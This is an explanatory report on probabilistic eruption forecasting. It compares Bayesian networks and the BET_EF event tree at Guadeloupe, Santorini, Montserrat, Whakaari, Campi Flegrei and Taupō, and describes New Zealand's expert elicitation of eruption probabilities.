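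The calculation also works with gaps in the data. If bad weather grounds the gas flights, the software uses the remaining signals and gives the probability of each possible gas reading.

### Why the arrows run from cause to symptom

The arrows could instead run from the signals to the eruption. Experts would then need to estimate the probability of eruption for every combination of signals, or 1,024 probabilities for ten yes-or-no signals. Christophersen and colleagues point out that some combinations may be so rare that any estimate is very uncertain. With arrows from cause to symptom, experts need only a base rate and two numbers for each signal.

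Questions that run from cause to effect also suit the way volcanologists explain a volcano. *Understanding causality and uncertainty in volcanic observations* (Sheldrake, Aspinall and colleagues, 2017) contrasts this with an event tree, which runs from what people observe to what may follow and often leaves the magma's behaviour implicit.

Leaving out arrows reduces the number of probabilities the experts must estimate, but for each missing arrow between two signals, the experts are assuming that the two are independent once the state of the magma is known. Tropical rain can break that assumption because it can both disturb a tiltmeter and wash sulphur dioxide out of volcanic steam. To allow for this, the experts would have to add a node for rain and use larger probability tables for both signals.

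### The Guadeloupe crisis of 1976

La Soufrière on Guadeloupe had produced several steam explosions since European settlement, but its last confirmed major magmatic eruption was in about 1530. Instruments there recorded about 15 earthquakes a month until mid-1975, and 607 in March 1976. On 8 July the volcano exploded unexpectedly, and some 25,000 people fled without waiting for an order. Two days later the prefect, the French state's chief official on the island, asked them to return to normal life, and nearly all were back by 22 July.

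Scientists disagreed about whether magma was rising. Haroun Tazieff, who headed the volcano observatories of a Paris research institute, thought it was not and that a deadly pyroclastic flow was extremely unlikely. On 10 August John Tomblin, the head of Trinidad's seismic research unit, estimated a 25% probability that magma was present and, if it was, a 50% probability of a large eruption. Multiplying these gives a probability of about 12% for a large magmatic eruption.

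Two days later, other scientists reported that an ash sample contained 40% fresh glass. Fresh glass forms when new magma cools quickly, so the finding suggested that magma was close to the surface. On 15 August Tomblin and two colleagues told officials that the process was "irreversible", and the prefect ordered 73,600 people to leave within a day. The next day, the prefect put the probability that nothing would happen at 1 in 10,000.

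In September, Los Alamos National Laboratory reported that ash from the July explosion contained no fresh glass. The fragments that had caused alarm were probably pumice from the eruption of 1530. Tazieff, who had come back and contradicted the scientists who favoured evacuation, lost his post as head of the observatories in October. In November, an international committee endorsed the evacuation but recommended that people return. By March 1977 the volcano had exploded 26 times without a magmatic eruption or any deaths.

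Komorowski, Hincks and colleagues (2015), in *Improving crisis decision-making at times of uncertain volcanic unrest (Guadeloupe, 1976)*, describe a public debate in which a few opinionated experts offered opposing "truths". Some islanders still consider the evacuation unnecessary, and the crisis left a lasting distrust of science.

The most widely accepted explanation is that magma rose, heated the groundwater and stalled, which volcanologists call a *failed eruption*. A rival explanation is that, without any new magma, minerals sealed the channels through which hot groundwater circulated, and pressure built up behind them. The disagreement matters for any network because, as Sheldrake and colleagues point out, volcanologists can only infer the causes of past unrest, whereas doctors can often check a diagnosis after a patient's death. Volcanologists therefore have to fill in many of the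 network's tables by judgement.

### The same evidence in a network

Hincks, Komorowski and colleagues (2014), in *Retrospective analysis of uncertain eruption precursors at La Soufrière volcano, Guadeloupe, 1975–77*, built a Bayesian network to find out what the evidence of 1976 could have supported. Seven volcanologists, drawn from the authors and their colleagues, met for two days in November 2007 and gave 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles for 62 quantities. Some of them knew the crisis very well. The analysts weighted them equally because the group was small and its specialisms varied.

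The hidden nodes represented whether magma had intruded at a depth of at least five kilometres, whether it was rising from there, and how it affected the groundwater and the shape of the ground. Ten observable nodes represented recorded earthquakes, felt earthquakes, overall seismicity, shallow earthquakes, continuous tremor, two kinds of tilt measurement, steam vents, sulphur dioxide and fresh glass. The possible outcomes for the next three months were no eruption, a steam eruption, a magmatic eruption or a magmatic blast.

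*A Bayesian Belief Network for a retrospective analysis of the 1976 Guadeloupe volcanic crisis* shows how much the signals differed in diagnostic value. The table gives the group's pooled medians for four of them, with the likelihood ratios they imply.

| Signal | Hidden condition | Probability with the condition | Probability without it | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 120 earthquakes a month | Magma intruding at depth | 56% | 1% | 58 |
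| Fresh glass in the ash | Magma rising | 79% | 16% | 5 |
| Sulphur dioxide | Magma rising | 69% | 50% | 1.4 |
| High tilt on experimental tiltmeters | Deep source of deformation | 82% | 75% | 1.1 |

The ratio of 58 is much less certain than it looks. The pooled range for so many earthquakes *without* an intrusion ran from almost zero to 12%, and at 12% the ratio would be only about 5. The 50% figure for sulphur dioxide is also doubtful, because several experts answered exactly 50% with no range, which may have meant that they did not know. The software treats such an answer as meaning that the gas appears half the time.

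The earthquake ratio also applies to intrusion, and most intrusions do not lead to an eruption. *Mutual information* is a better guide to a signal's value for the forecast. It is the share of the uncertainty about the eruption that knowing the signal would remove on average. According to *Mutual Information percentage (MI%) calculated for eruption node*, shallow earthquakes would remove 13%, fresh glass 5.5%, sulphur dioxide 1.2% and the experimental tiltmeters 1%. So even the best single signal was weak, and the glass, which had such influence in August 1976, would remove less than half as much uncertainty as shallow earthquakes.

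The team then entered the observations available on each date. To include the experts' uncertainty in the forecast, they ran the network 10,000 times with numbers drawn from the experts' ranges. The table below shows the mean probabilities from *Marginal distributions for probability of eruption*, with the 5–95% ranges in brackets.

| Date | No eruption | Steam eruption | Magmatic eruption | Magmatic blast |
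|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 July 1975 | 98% (93–100) | 2% (0–7) | 0.1% (0–0.4) | 0.1% (0–0.4) |
| 9 July 1976 | 58% (13–92) | 12% (0–39) | 15% (0–55) | 15% (0–56) |
| 13 and 29 August 1976 | 63% (16–94) | 12% (0–36) | 12% (0–48) | 12% (0–50) |
| 31 August 1976 | 48% (7–89) | 12% (0–43) | 20% (0–65) | 20% (0–65) |
| 30 November 1976 | 89% (60–100) | 7% (0–25) | 2% (0–11) | 2% (0–11) |
| 1 March 1977 | 84% (36–100) | 7% (0–27) | 5% (0–25) | 4% (0–24) |

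Hincks and colleagues conclude that the evacuation was defensible, but that some scientists could not justify their very definite views. The probability of any magmatic eruption peaked at about 40% on 31 August, two weeks after the evacuation. Two days before the evacuation it was about 25%, slightly lower than on 9 July, just before the prefect sent people home. Still, 25% is high for an event that could have killed thousands. The ranges are wide enough to include both Tomblin's 12% and a figure several times higher.

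The experts already knew that the volcano had not erupted magma and that the glass was a false alarm. They tried to use only the evidence available in 1976 but admitted that they could not recreate the thinking of the time. A forecast made in hindsight is therefore weak evidence of how the method would have performed during the crisis.

The network did poorly on steam explosions. On 9 July, the day after the first explosion, it put the probability of a steam eruption in the next three months at only 12%, yet three more followed that month. The network had no arrow from past explosions to future ones, so the explosion of 8 July had no effect on the forecast. Hincks and colleagues acknowledge that adding such a link would improve the network.

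Multiplying many small probabilities can also give absurdly small results. When every signal was normal, the median probability of a magmatic eruption within three months was about 1 in 100 billion. Yet on the nearby island of St Vincent, two eruptions in the 1970s began after almost no recorded earthquakes, although there were few instruments there. The authors say their figures for such extreme cases are not definitive.

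### Santorini: a network built in hours

In January 2011, earthquakes increased beneath Santorini and the ground began to swell. A year later the British government, concerned about its citizens there, needed urgent advice. Aspinall and Woo (2014) describe the network they built. Aspinall chose its numbers alone, in a few hours, and both authors call them provisional.

Eruptions at Santorini had come about 70 years apart on average. Aspinall and Woo set the base rate of magmatic activity at about 2% a year, which included a 0.5% probability that magma would intrude without erupting. The "non-magmatic" outcome covered everything else, including unrest caused by ordinary fault movement. The four signals were earthquakes from breaking rock, low-frequency earthquakes or tremor, swelling, and gas with a magmatic composition.

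| Outcome within a year | Before any signals | All four negative | All four positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-magmatic | 98% | 99.98% | 0.19% |
| Failed intrusion | 0.5% | 0.012% | 15.9% |
| Lava flow or dome | 1.4% | 0.0055% | 76.6% |
| Explosion | 0.1% | 0.00003% | 7.3% |

The signals in this network are very good at detecting magma but poor at showing whether it will erupt. Together, the four positive signals have a likelihood ratio of about 28,000 for a lava eruption against a non-magmatic year, but only about 1.7 for a lava eruption against a failed intrusion.

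The 77% therefore depends heavily on the assumption that eruptions are three times as common as failed intrusions. Aspinall and Woo write that there was no basis for estimating how often intrusions fail at Santorini. If failed intrusions were as common as eruptions, the probability of a lava eruption given the same four signals would be 58%. If failed intrusions were ten times as common as Aspinall and Woo assumed, it would be 32%.

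Later events suggest that the network's assumed rate of one failed intrusion in 200 years was too low. The unrest of 2011–12 died down without an eruption, and in 2025 magma rose near the island and stalled. If magma also caused the earlier unrest, as most scientists presumed, there were two failed intrusions in about 15 years.

Listing failed intrusion as an outcome was still better than listing only eruption and no magma. With only those two outcomes, four positive signals would have made an eruption seem almost certain. The non-magmatic outcome similarly allowed for another explanation of the signals. Aspinall and Woo warn that volcanologists in a crisis can easily forget that faults may be responsible, and that a strong earthquake on Santorini could kill more people than the volcano.

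### Adding time

The networks for Guadeloupe and Santorini treated each date separately, so they could not distinguish a steady level of gas from one that had doubled in a month. A *dynamic* network links the state of the volcano at one time to its state at earlier times, but it needs many more probabilities.

Aspinall and Woo sketched a compromise they call a time-stepping network. It repeats the outcome and its four signals at successive dates, days or months apart, and links the dates. New observations also revise the estimates for earlier dates. If gas rises in March, it becomes more likely that the earthquakes in February also came from magma. The paper's examples are hypothetical, and Aspinall and Woo thought preparing such a network for real use would take much more work.

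### The Montserrat network of October 2013

By October 2013 the volcano on Montserrat had produced no lava for more than three years. The Scientific Advisory Committee's strict test for the end of the eruption required at least a year with no low-frequency earthquakes linked to magma, less than 50 tonnes of sulphur dioxide a day and no swelling from deep pressure. Sheldrake and colleagues built a Bayesian network that could use the same three kinds of data without such thresholds.

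Ten experts from the observatory's staff and the committee first judged whether the volcano was still in a *persistent* regime, in which pauses last about as long as eruptions, or had entered an *episodic* one, in which pauses last far longer than eruptions. This gave a base rate. They then used gas, earthquakes and deformation separately to judge whether conditions in the shallow magma reservoir were making an eruption more likely. The network averaged these three judgements, giving more weight to the more certain ones. Averaging avoids counting three signs of the same magma as independent evidence, but it also prevents signals that are independent from reinforcing each other.

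| Next eruption | Before the monitoring data | After the monitoring data |
|---|---|---|
| Within 1 year | 38% | 32% |
| In 1 to 5 years | 38% | 35% |
| In 5 to 30 years | 15% | 20% |
| After 30 years or more | 9% | 13% |

The monitoring data made little difference, because the experts put the probability that the reservoir was becoming more dangerous at close to 50%. They disagreed most about deformation, which some thought was levelling off and others thought was continuing. By contrast, continuing gas emissions strongly influenced the base rate and were the main reason the group considered a persistent regime more than twice as likely as an episodic one.

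The network gave a total probability of 67% for an eruption within five years, and none happened. An outcome with a one-in-three chance is not very surprising, so this is weak evidence about the method.

The experts may not have judged the signals separately, even where the network had no arrow between them. Those who saw danger in the gas data tended to see it in the earthquakes and deformation too, perhaps because they had formed an overall view of the volcano and applied it to each signal.

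### Can experts weigh a few signals in their heads?

Aspinall and Woo claim that even three or four signals are too many to weigh mentally. Their four signals can occur in 36 combinations, because two have three possible states and the other two have two. Experts can also easily make mistakes when signals share a cause, as in the example of stalled intrusions. But Aspinall and Woo did not compare experts' unaided estimates with calculated ones, so they did not show how large experts' errors are.

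Montserrat provides one such comparison. At the same meeting, the experts also estimated directly how likely it was that nothing significant would happen in the next 12 months. Their pooled estimate was 67%, and the network gave a 68% probability of no eruption within a year.

Sheldrake and colleagues found this encouraging but recognised that it raises the question of whether the network was worth the effort. The result shows that the claim is too strong as a general rule, but not that experts could manage when several signals change sharply at once. This was an easy case, because the monitoring data changed the estimate by only six percentage points and the same people supplied both answers. On Montserrat, the network's main advantage was that it separated the influence of the gas record from that of the other evidence, which cannot be done from a single figure of 67%.

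### The Whakaari pilot

The largest of these networks was the pilot for Whakaari. Christophersen and colleagues adapted the Guadeloupe design to help the monitoring team judge when fieldwork was safe. They tried to include everything the team regularly monitored. The resulting network had 30 variables: four hidden processes, three types of eruption and 23 observable signals. Eleven experts estimated 120 probabilities, each with an 80% range.

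The experts agreed well on only 22 of the 120 questions. On 43, one or two people differed markedly from the rest, and on 17 the group split into two camps. On the remaining 38, answers were spread very widely.

Some of this disagreement came from the questions. To keep the number of probabilities manageable, the designers gave each variable two states, such as a "high rate" of earthquakes or no "high rate". The experts did not agree on where "high" began. They objected that a signal could be well above normal and still fall just short of the threshold, citing the earthquakes before the deadly explosion at Ontake in 2014.

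The designers therefore let each expert choose a threshold and write it down. The thresholds ranged from 5 to 100 a day for one kind of earthquake, and from 250 to 3,000 tonnes a day for carbon dioxide. Because the thresholds differed, the team could not properly combine the experts' answers once anyone observed a signal, and combining them was the main purpose of the network. Christophersen and colleagues concluded that volcano monitoring needs networks that accept continuous measurements.

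The eruption probabilities without any signals did not have this problem, because everyone used the same definitions of an eruption and of the hidden processes. The pooled probability of an explosive eruption with effects beyond the crater was about 28% a month, and individual experts' answers implied probabilities from 3% to 81%. The observed monthly rate since 2001 was about 2%, and even in the much more active period before that it was only 14%.

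The software calculated the 28% from the experts' answers about rising magma, disturbed groundwater and sealed vents, along with the chance of an eruption under each combination. The experts had not estimated the 28% directly. Several answers that each seem reasonable can produce an unreasonable result, particularly when nobody has observed how often the hidden processes occur.

Christophersen and colleagues show how two experts' networks would respond to a high rate of earthquakes. For one expert, the monthly probability of a steam eruption rose from 0.6% to 1.4%. For the other, it rose from 10% to 25%. The likelihood ratios were fairly close, at about 2 and 3, even though the experts may have had different thresholds in mind for a "high" rate. Most of the gap between 1.4% and 25% came from the experts' different starting probabilities.

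Before anyone uses the network, comparing its starting probability with the eruption record can show whether that probability is too high. The experts could then revisit the answers that produced it, but the pilot did not have the resources for that discussion.

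## Thresholds for abnormal signals, agreed before the crisis, at Campi Flegrei

The Whakaari pilot had problems partly because its experts had no common definition of a "high" signal. While Campi Flegrei in Italy was fairly quiet, volcanologists spent about five years agreeing on which signals to watch and the level at which each becomes abnormal. A formula then turns the readings into a probability of eruption, so the experts never have to state one themselves.

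Campi Flegrei is a caldera, a broad depression left by very large eruptions. Several hundred thousand people live inside it, and about a million live next to it in Naples. It last erupted in 1538, some 4,000 years after the previous eruption. The ground then sank for about four centuries and began to rise in the 1950s. In 1982–84 it rose by up to 1.79 metres, and the authorities evacuated about 40,000 people from the town of Pozzuoli, but no eruption followed. The only accounts of a build-up to an eruption there are 16th-century chronicles, so nobody knows what modern instruments would record before one.

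### From readings to a probability

Warner Marzocchi, Laura Sandri and Jacopo Selva published the general method, the Bayesian Event Tree for Eruption Forecasting (BET_EF), in 2008. *Operational eruption forecasting at high-risk volcanoes* (Selva, Marzocchi and colleagues, 2012) adapted it to Campi Flegrei. Like the trees used on Montserrat, it multiplies probabilities along a path. It has three nodes: whether there is unrest, whether moving magma is causing it, and whether that magma will erupt within a month.

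**P(eruption) = P(unrest) × P(magma, given unrest) × P(eruption, given magma and unrest)**

The tree covers only eruptions of magma. It leaves out steam explosions, which could also threaten people within a few kilometres of the vent.

Most measured signals have a lower and an upper threshold. In the final list for Campi Flegrei, fewer than five small earthquakes a day is normal and more than 15 is certainly abnormal. Between the two thresholds, the *degree of anomaly*, z, rises smoothly from 0 to 1:

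**z = ½ × [1 + sin(πf − π/2)]**

Here f is the fraction of the distance from the lower threshold to the upper one that the reading has covered. Ten earthquakes a day is halfway, so z is 0.5. At 7.5 a day z is 0.15, and at 12.5 it is 0.85. This partly answers the Whakaari experts' complaint that a signal just short of a single cut-off would be ignored. Other signals, such as new fractures or acid gases, are either present or absent, so z is 1 or 0. The Campi Flegrei experts also set how long each anomaly stays relevant, which they called its *inertia*. A new fracture counts for three months and the appearance of acid gases for a week.

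At the first node, the probability of unrest equals the largest degree of anomaly among the signals, so one clearly abnormal signal is enough. At the magma and eruption nodes, each signal also has a weight, w. The model adds up the weighted anomalies to get a score, Z, and converts the score into a probability:

**Z = sum of w × z**

**P = 1 − a × e^(−bZ)**

With no anomalies, Z is zero and the probability is 1 − a. The number b determines how fast the probability rises as anomalies accumulate.

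In *From the detection of monitoring anomalies to the probabilistic forecast* (2024), Marzocchi, Sandri and colleagues dropped b, which is the same as setting it to 1, and used 0.9 for a in an example for the magma node. The table below uses their formula and the experts' final thresholds and weights for four of the node's ten signals. The readings are invented, and the other six signals are assumed to be normal.

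| Signal | Thresholds | Reading | Degree of anomaly | Weight | Contribution to Z | Probability of moving magma so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No anomalies yet | | | | | | 10% |
| Earthquakes deeper than 3.5 km, per day | 2–20 | 11 | 0.50 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 43% |
| Uplift over three months, cm | 5–15 | 12.5 | 0.85 | 1 | 0.85 | 76% |
| New fractures | Yes or no | Yes | 1 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 80% |
| Tremor | Yes or no | No | 0 | 1 | 0 | 80% |

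The probability of unrest is 1 in this example, because 12.5 centimetres of uplift in three months is well above the first node's upper threshold of 6 centimetres. If no signal at the eruption node is abnormal and the same 10% minimum applies there, the probability of an eruption within a month is 1 × 0.80 × 0.10, or 8%.

### What the formula assumes

Marzocchi and colleagues justify the formula with an idea from information theory, where −ln(P) measures how surprising an outcome of probability P would be. They apply this to the event *not* happening:

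**−ln(1 − P) = k + Z**

The left-hand side is zero if the event is impossible and grows without limit as the event approaches certainty. Each anomaly adds a fixed amount to it. The constant k, which equals −ln(a), allows for warning signs that the instruments would miss, so it should be larger at a poorly monitored volcano. The method is called entropy-based, after the measure of uncertainty in information theory.

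With a at 0.9 in this formula, one full anomaly of weight 1 raises the probability of moving magma from 10% to 67%. A signal that by itself should make moving magma 95% probable would need a weight of about 2.9. But the experts at Campi Flegrei did not choose their weights with such figures in mind, and they never endorsed the 67%. They gave each signal a 1 or a 2 for how informative it was, and the formula turned these weights into probabilities. Selva and colleagues regard this as an advantage, because many volcanologists are not used to thinking in probabilities.

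The wider model uses Bayesian statistics, but this formula is not Bayes' rule. The first full anomaly of weight 1 has the effect of a likelihood ratio of about 18, the second 3.6 and the third 3, regardless of which signals they are. The falling ratios give some protection against counting the same magma several times when it causes several signals. However, the ratios fall just as much for independent signals, and with enough anomalies the probability still approaches 100%.

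A normal reading also never lowers the result. In the worked example, the absence of tremor left the probability at 80%, whereas in a Bayesian network the absence of an expected signal lowers the probability of magma. Marzocchi and colleagues considered scaling the weights to add up to 1, which would have made normal readings count, but decided against it because they think each anomaly has its own physical meaning, however many other things the observatory measures. As a result, adding a signal to the list can raise the probability but never lower it.

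### The switch between quiet and unrest

When no signal is abnormal, the model uses *background* probabilities, based on past unrest and eruptions, instead of these weights. Selva and colleagues counted 306 months from 1981 to 2009 that began without unrest. Unrest started in the equivalent of 7.4 of them, with partial anomalies counted as fractions. This gives a probability of about 2.7% that unrest will begin in a given month.

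They set the probability at the magma node to 50%, because scientists still disagree about what caused the past unrest. They started the eruption node from a worldwide record in which about one in six episodes of unrest at similar calderas ended in eruption. If half of those episodes involved moving magma, about one in three magmatic episodes led to an eruption. By their estimate, Campi Flegrei has had 3.7 magmatic episodes since 1981 without an eruption, which lowered the figure to about 12%.

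Multiplying the three gives 0.16% a month, with an 80% range from 0.004% to 0.4%. That is about 2% a year, far higher than an estimate from the volcano's eruption record alone would be. Selva and colleagues intended the figure to reflect the long-term uplift, so it applies to a restless caldera and not to the centuries when the ground was sinking. It still depends heavily on data from other calderas and on an even split between magma and other causes.

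Once a signal is clearly abnormal, the model switches to the anomaly scores, and the probability can jump. According to *Short-Term Eruption Forecasting for Crisis Decision-Support in the Auckland Volcanic Field* (Wild, Bebbington and Lindsay, 2022), the parameter *a* in the original software was equally likely to take any value between 0.5 and 1. Its average is therefore 0.75, so a node with no anomalies has an average probability of 25%. When unrest is certain but there is no specific sign of magma or eruption, the model would give a monthly eruption probability of 25% × 25%, or about 6%. A single signal at the first node can therefore raise the probability to about 40 times the background figure.

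### Five rounds of questions

Selva and colleagues list 36 researchers who took part in at least one of the five rounds. Before each round they held seminars and debated the previous results. Each expert then answered alone. Every expert chose signals for each node and proposed thresholds for them. After the second round, a committee wrote a standard list of signals with exact definitions.

The experts also weighted one another. Each could give one or two points to up to five colleagues for their understanding of the volcano, and an expert's weight was the total received. The weights therefore depended on reputation, not on answers to test questions as they had on Montserrat. The organisers set each threshold at the weighted median of the experts' proposals, and reduced the weight of signals with moderate support. New fractures, for example, had a weight of only 0.2 at the magma node.

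| Round | Earthquakes per day: lower and upper thresholds for unrest | Smallest magnitude counted | Uplift in cm per month: lower and upper thresholds for unrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–85 | None stated | 1–50 |
| 2 | 2–15 | Not yet decided | 2–10 |
| 3 | 15–85 | 3.0, as printed | 2–7 |
| 4 | 2–5 | 1.3 | 1.2–2 |
| 5 | 5–15 | 0.8 | 0.7–1.3 |

The earthquake thresholds vary between rounds partly because the smallest magnitude counted also changed. It fell from 1.3 in the fourth round to 0.8 in the fifth. As a rule of thumb, earthquakes become about ten times as common with each drop of one magnitude, so a drop of half a magnitude roughly triples the count. The fourth round's 2–5 a day therefore corresponds to about 6–16 a day in the fifth, which is almost what the experts chose. The magnitude printed for the third round is probably a misprint, since even 15 earthquakes a day of magnitude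 3 would be extraordinary.

The uplift thresholds are a better sign of convergence, as the gap between them shrank from 49 centimetres a month to 0.6. Selva and colleagues attribute such changes to experts becoming more willing to admit the limits of their own models and give up favoured definitions. Changes in attendance may also have contributed, since only six of the 18 participants they list for the last round had taken part in the first.

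The researchers repeated the analysis with equal weights for all experts. The medians were similar but the spread was generally wider, which they count in favour of weighting by peer votes. The narrower spread shows that well-regarded experts agreed more closely, but without an eruption to test the thresholds, nobody can say whether they were also more accurate.

Confidence was lowest at the eruption node. The experts had instrumental records of unrest at Campi Flegrei but none of an eruption, so they relied mostly on yes-or-no signs such as accelerating earthquakes, tremor, acid gases and steam explosions.

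### The crisis of 1982–84 in hindsight

Selva and colleagues then ran the finished model on the records from 1981 to 2010. From mid-1982 it gave a 100% probability of unrest, about 70% for moving magma and about 20% for an eruption within a month. The eruption probability peaked at nearly 40% between June and September 1983, just before the evacuation in October. It fell to around 10% in late 1984 and stayed below 10% during the smaller uplifts after 2000.

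With the original settings, a 70% probability of magma and no anomalies at the eruption node would give 70% × 25%, or about 18%. Much of the 20% may therefore have come from the formula's minimum rather than from any sign that an eruption was close.

One two-year period without an eruption does not refute the model. Its probability would have been about 0.5% if each month had carried an independent 20% chance, but the same uncertainty about the magma applied to every month, and the model puts a wide range around its average. The outcome still gives more reason to think the figures were too high than too low.

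Selva and colleagues report that the peak matches how some volcanologists saw the danger at the time. They cite a personal communication from two colleagues, one of whom took part in all five rounds. The experts also knew about the crisis when they chose the thresholds, so the agreement is weak evidence for the model.

Marzocchi and colleagues reran the magma node with their 2024 formula, using only signals available in the 1980s. The probability that magma was moving reached 76% in September 1983, after a fracture had opened near the Solfatara crater and deep earthquakes had struck on 10 September. The 80% range around that figure is 58% to 91% if the experts' choices of thresholds carry as much information as ten past observations, and wider with less confidence in those choices.

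### Why fix the rules early, and how they go out of date

The main argument for agreeing on thresholds in quiet times is that scientists can examine and dispute them without the pressure of an emergency. During a crisis, the model gives a new probability as soon as new readings arrive. Political pressure cannot change the result unless someone openly changes the rules, and other scientists can reproduce it. Marzocchi and colleagues add that convening experts to estimate probabilities directly is too slow when a volcano is changing quickly. Selva and colleagues still intended the model to support expert panels rather than replace them, and a panel can consider a signal that is not on the list.

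However, thresholds agreed in advance can become outdated as knowledge, instruments and the volcano itself change. In Auckland, New Zealand, scientists built a version of BET_EF for a simulated eruption in 2008. It performed well, but Wild and colleagues rebuilt it in 2022 because researchers had since learned much more about the size of the volcanic field and the ages and styles of its past eruptions. Wild's team also wanted a more formal consultation than the brief, informal one of 2008.

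Wild and colleagues found that the software had changed too. A newer program used single values for a and b instead of ranges, and the same values at every node. It therefore no longer updated a and b from past unrest, and they had to alter the code to restore the original method.

At Campi Flegrei the current uplift began in 2005 and has sped up since. *Forecasting the evolution of the current unrest of Campi Flegrei* (Ferrara, Selva and colleagues, 2025) calculates a daily probability that shallow magma movement is driving the unrest, and a probability of eruption within a month. The probability of magma movement was "not negligible", while the probability of eruption stayed roughly constant. Experts had agreed on the thresholds for abnormal signals in a sixth round of elicitation in 2015, years before the strongest activity.

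Ferrara, Marzocchi and colleagues (2024), in *Forecasting the evolution of volcanic unrest*, presented a recalibration to account for the recent increase in activity. When they applied it to 2023, moving magma was more likely than other causes only twice, in August and September. No signal at the eruption node was abnormal, so the probability of eruption changed only because the probability of magma did.

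*Earthquake engineering issues with bradyseism at Campi Flegrei* (Cito, Baraschino and Iervolino, 2025) reports that the ground was rising by a few centimetres a month by late 2025. Under the fifth round's rules, anything above 1.3 centimetres a month counts as certain unrest. The first node would therefore stay at 100% in worrying and ordinary weeks alike. Under the 2024 formula, three months of uplift at 3 centimetres a month would also raise the probability of moving magma from 10% to 36%, with no other anomaly. The experts defined unrest as a departure from normal behaviour during a long, slow uplift, and normal behaviour has since changed.

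PreventionWeb's *AI model reveals hidden earthquake swarms and faults* describes a machine-learning tool that finds many earthquakes missing from the earlier records. Italy's National Institute of Geophysics and Volcanology now runs it. If the observatory compared the new counts with a threshold based on older ones, the volcano could appear more restless because detection had improved. Counting only earthquakes above a set magnitude prevents this, provided that the older instruments reliably detected all of those.

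The latest extension of the tree, *Towards a complete and quantitative description of the hazard at Campi Flegrei* (Ferrara, Selva and colleagues, 2026), combines the entropy-based method with probabilities for where a vent would open, how large the eruption would be and what areas it would affect. This gives emergency planners more of the information they need, but any error in the thresholds will carry through to the hazard maps.

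### Taupō and the effect of new instruments

Taupō, a caldera beneath a lake in New Zealand, is the clearest example of instruments changing the result. *Development of a Bayesian event tree for short-term eruption onset forecasting* (Scott, Bebbington and colleagues, 2022) describes a BET_EF model built with 30 volcanologists and monitoring scientists. Two or three specialists in each field proposed signals and thresholds, which the whole group then refined. By the end of the workshop, the group had turned an early proposal of "many earthquakes" into 50 to 100 earthquakes a month above magnitude 2 and within 30 kilometres of the surface.

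Scott and colleagues applied the model to all 17 recorded episodes of unrest between 1877 and 2019, none of which ended in an eruption. The probabilities were not comparable over time, partly because later episodes came after a longer record of unrest without eruption, which affects what the model has learned. To remove this effect, the researchers reran the model on each episode as if the other 16 were already known.

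The second reason was the monitoring network, which substantially affected the probabilities of both magma and eruption. For episodes before 1985, the evidence comes largely from newspapers, reports of felt earthquakes and sparse catalogues. The unrest of 1922 is on record because it damaged the town and the lake shore sank by up to three metres. In 2019, instruments detected ground movements of ten millimetres or less. Nobody would have noticed such movements in 1922, and the model would have treated the ground as normal.

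Better instruments also make unrest seem to last longer, because they detect its faint beginnings. The median length was 90 days for the 13 earlier episodes and about 616 days for the four since 1985. When episodes are recorded as longer, the model gives a raised probability for more months, even if the volcano is behaving as it did before.

The workshop set a limit of magnitude 2 so that new sensors would not inflate the earthquake counts with small earthquakes that had always occurred. A limit like this cannot correct for a signal that nobody measured before. Scientists do not routinely monitor volcanic gas at Taupō, and the lake prevents measurements over the likely vent. If they find a way to monitor the gas, an abnormal reading could raise the probability of an eruption even if the gas had been escaping at that rate for decades.

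## When to ask again: eruption estimates at Whakaari and Ruapehu

A model like the one for Taupō can update its probability whenever someone enters new readings, but a panel of experts has to be asked again. New Zealand's volcano monitoring group asks its members for estimates on a fixed schedule, and again when something changes. Its estimates before and after a fatal eruption at Whakaari in 2019 show how much the timing of the question and the length of the forecast window can matter.

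### The New Zealand routine

In November 2012, four scientists were at Te Maari, a vent on the Tongariro volcano, a few minutes before it erupted. Three of them worked for GNS Science, the institute that monitors New Zealand's volcanoes. An investigation recommended that GNS quantify the risk of fieldwork, and *Evaluating life-safety risk for fieldwork on active volcanoes* (Deligne, Jolly and colleagues, 2018) describes the resulting procedure.

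A moderator emails the monitoring team a question that specifies an exact area and time window. In January 2016, for example, the moderator asked for the probability that an eruption at Whakaari would affect the area beyond the rim of the 1976–2000 craters within the next thirteen weeks. Experts reply with a best guess, a minimum and a maximum, and may add reasons. Only the moderator knows who has taken part. At least eight people, more than half the team, must answer, including a geochemist, a geophysicist and a geologist. GNS settled on eight because with that many, one person's answer made little difference to the result, although nobody had tested this statistically.

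All the experts have equal weight. The moderator puts every minimum, maximum and best guess into one list, counts the best guesses twice, and takes the 84th percentile. This is deliberately cautious, because the result determines how close staff may go to a vent. Deligne and colleagues admit the method has problems, partly because the experts disagree on what "minimum" and "maximum" mean.

The usual window is 13 weeks at alert level 1, four weeks at level 2 and one week during an eruption. The group asks again when the window runs out, when the alert level changes, or when any member of the team requests it.

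At Whakaari in 2016 the group held ten rounds. Six were scheduled, four were prompted by changes in alert level, and none was held on request. The four prompted rounds all came after the volcano had erupted or vented ash, two when the level was raised and two a few days later when it was lowered. The last round before the April eruption was a scheduled one held nine days earlier, and its estimates covered a 13-week window.

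### Converting one window into another

Probabilities for different windows can't be compared directly, so GNS converts them. If p(T) is the probability of an eruption within T days, the daily probability is:

**p(day) = 1 − (1 − p(T))^(1/T)**

A 9% chance of an eruption over 91 days means a 91% chance of no eruption. If the chance is the same every day, the probability of no eruption on a given day is the 91st root of 0.91, or about 0.999, so the daily probability of an eruption is about 0.1%.

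A month before the near miss at Te Maari, experts put the probability of an eruption at 8% over 90 days. A pessimistic reading of the historical record gave 27% over a year. Both come to about 0.09% a day, though the second looks much more alarming because it covers a longer period.

The formula assumes that every day in the window is equally dangerous and that the days are independent. Deligne and colleagues warn against using their method when the chance of an eruption is rising by the hour, because it would probably understate the danger by the time staff reached the volcano.

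### Why the alert level is not a forecast

New Zealand's Volcanic Alert Level runs from 0 to 5 and describes what a volcano is doing now. Level 0 means no unrest, level 1 minor unrest, and level 2 moderate to heightened unrest. Levels 3 to 5 are for eruptions of increasing size. GNS monitors volcanoes and publishes its findings through a programme called GeoNet. *Resources for Whakaari/White Island eruption information* (Ball, 2019) reproduces a GeoNet statement that a volcano can erupt from any level without warning.

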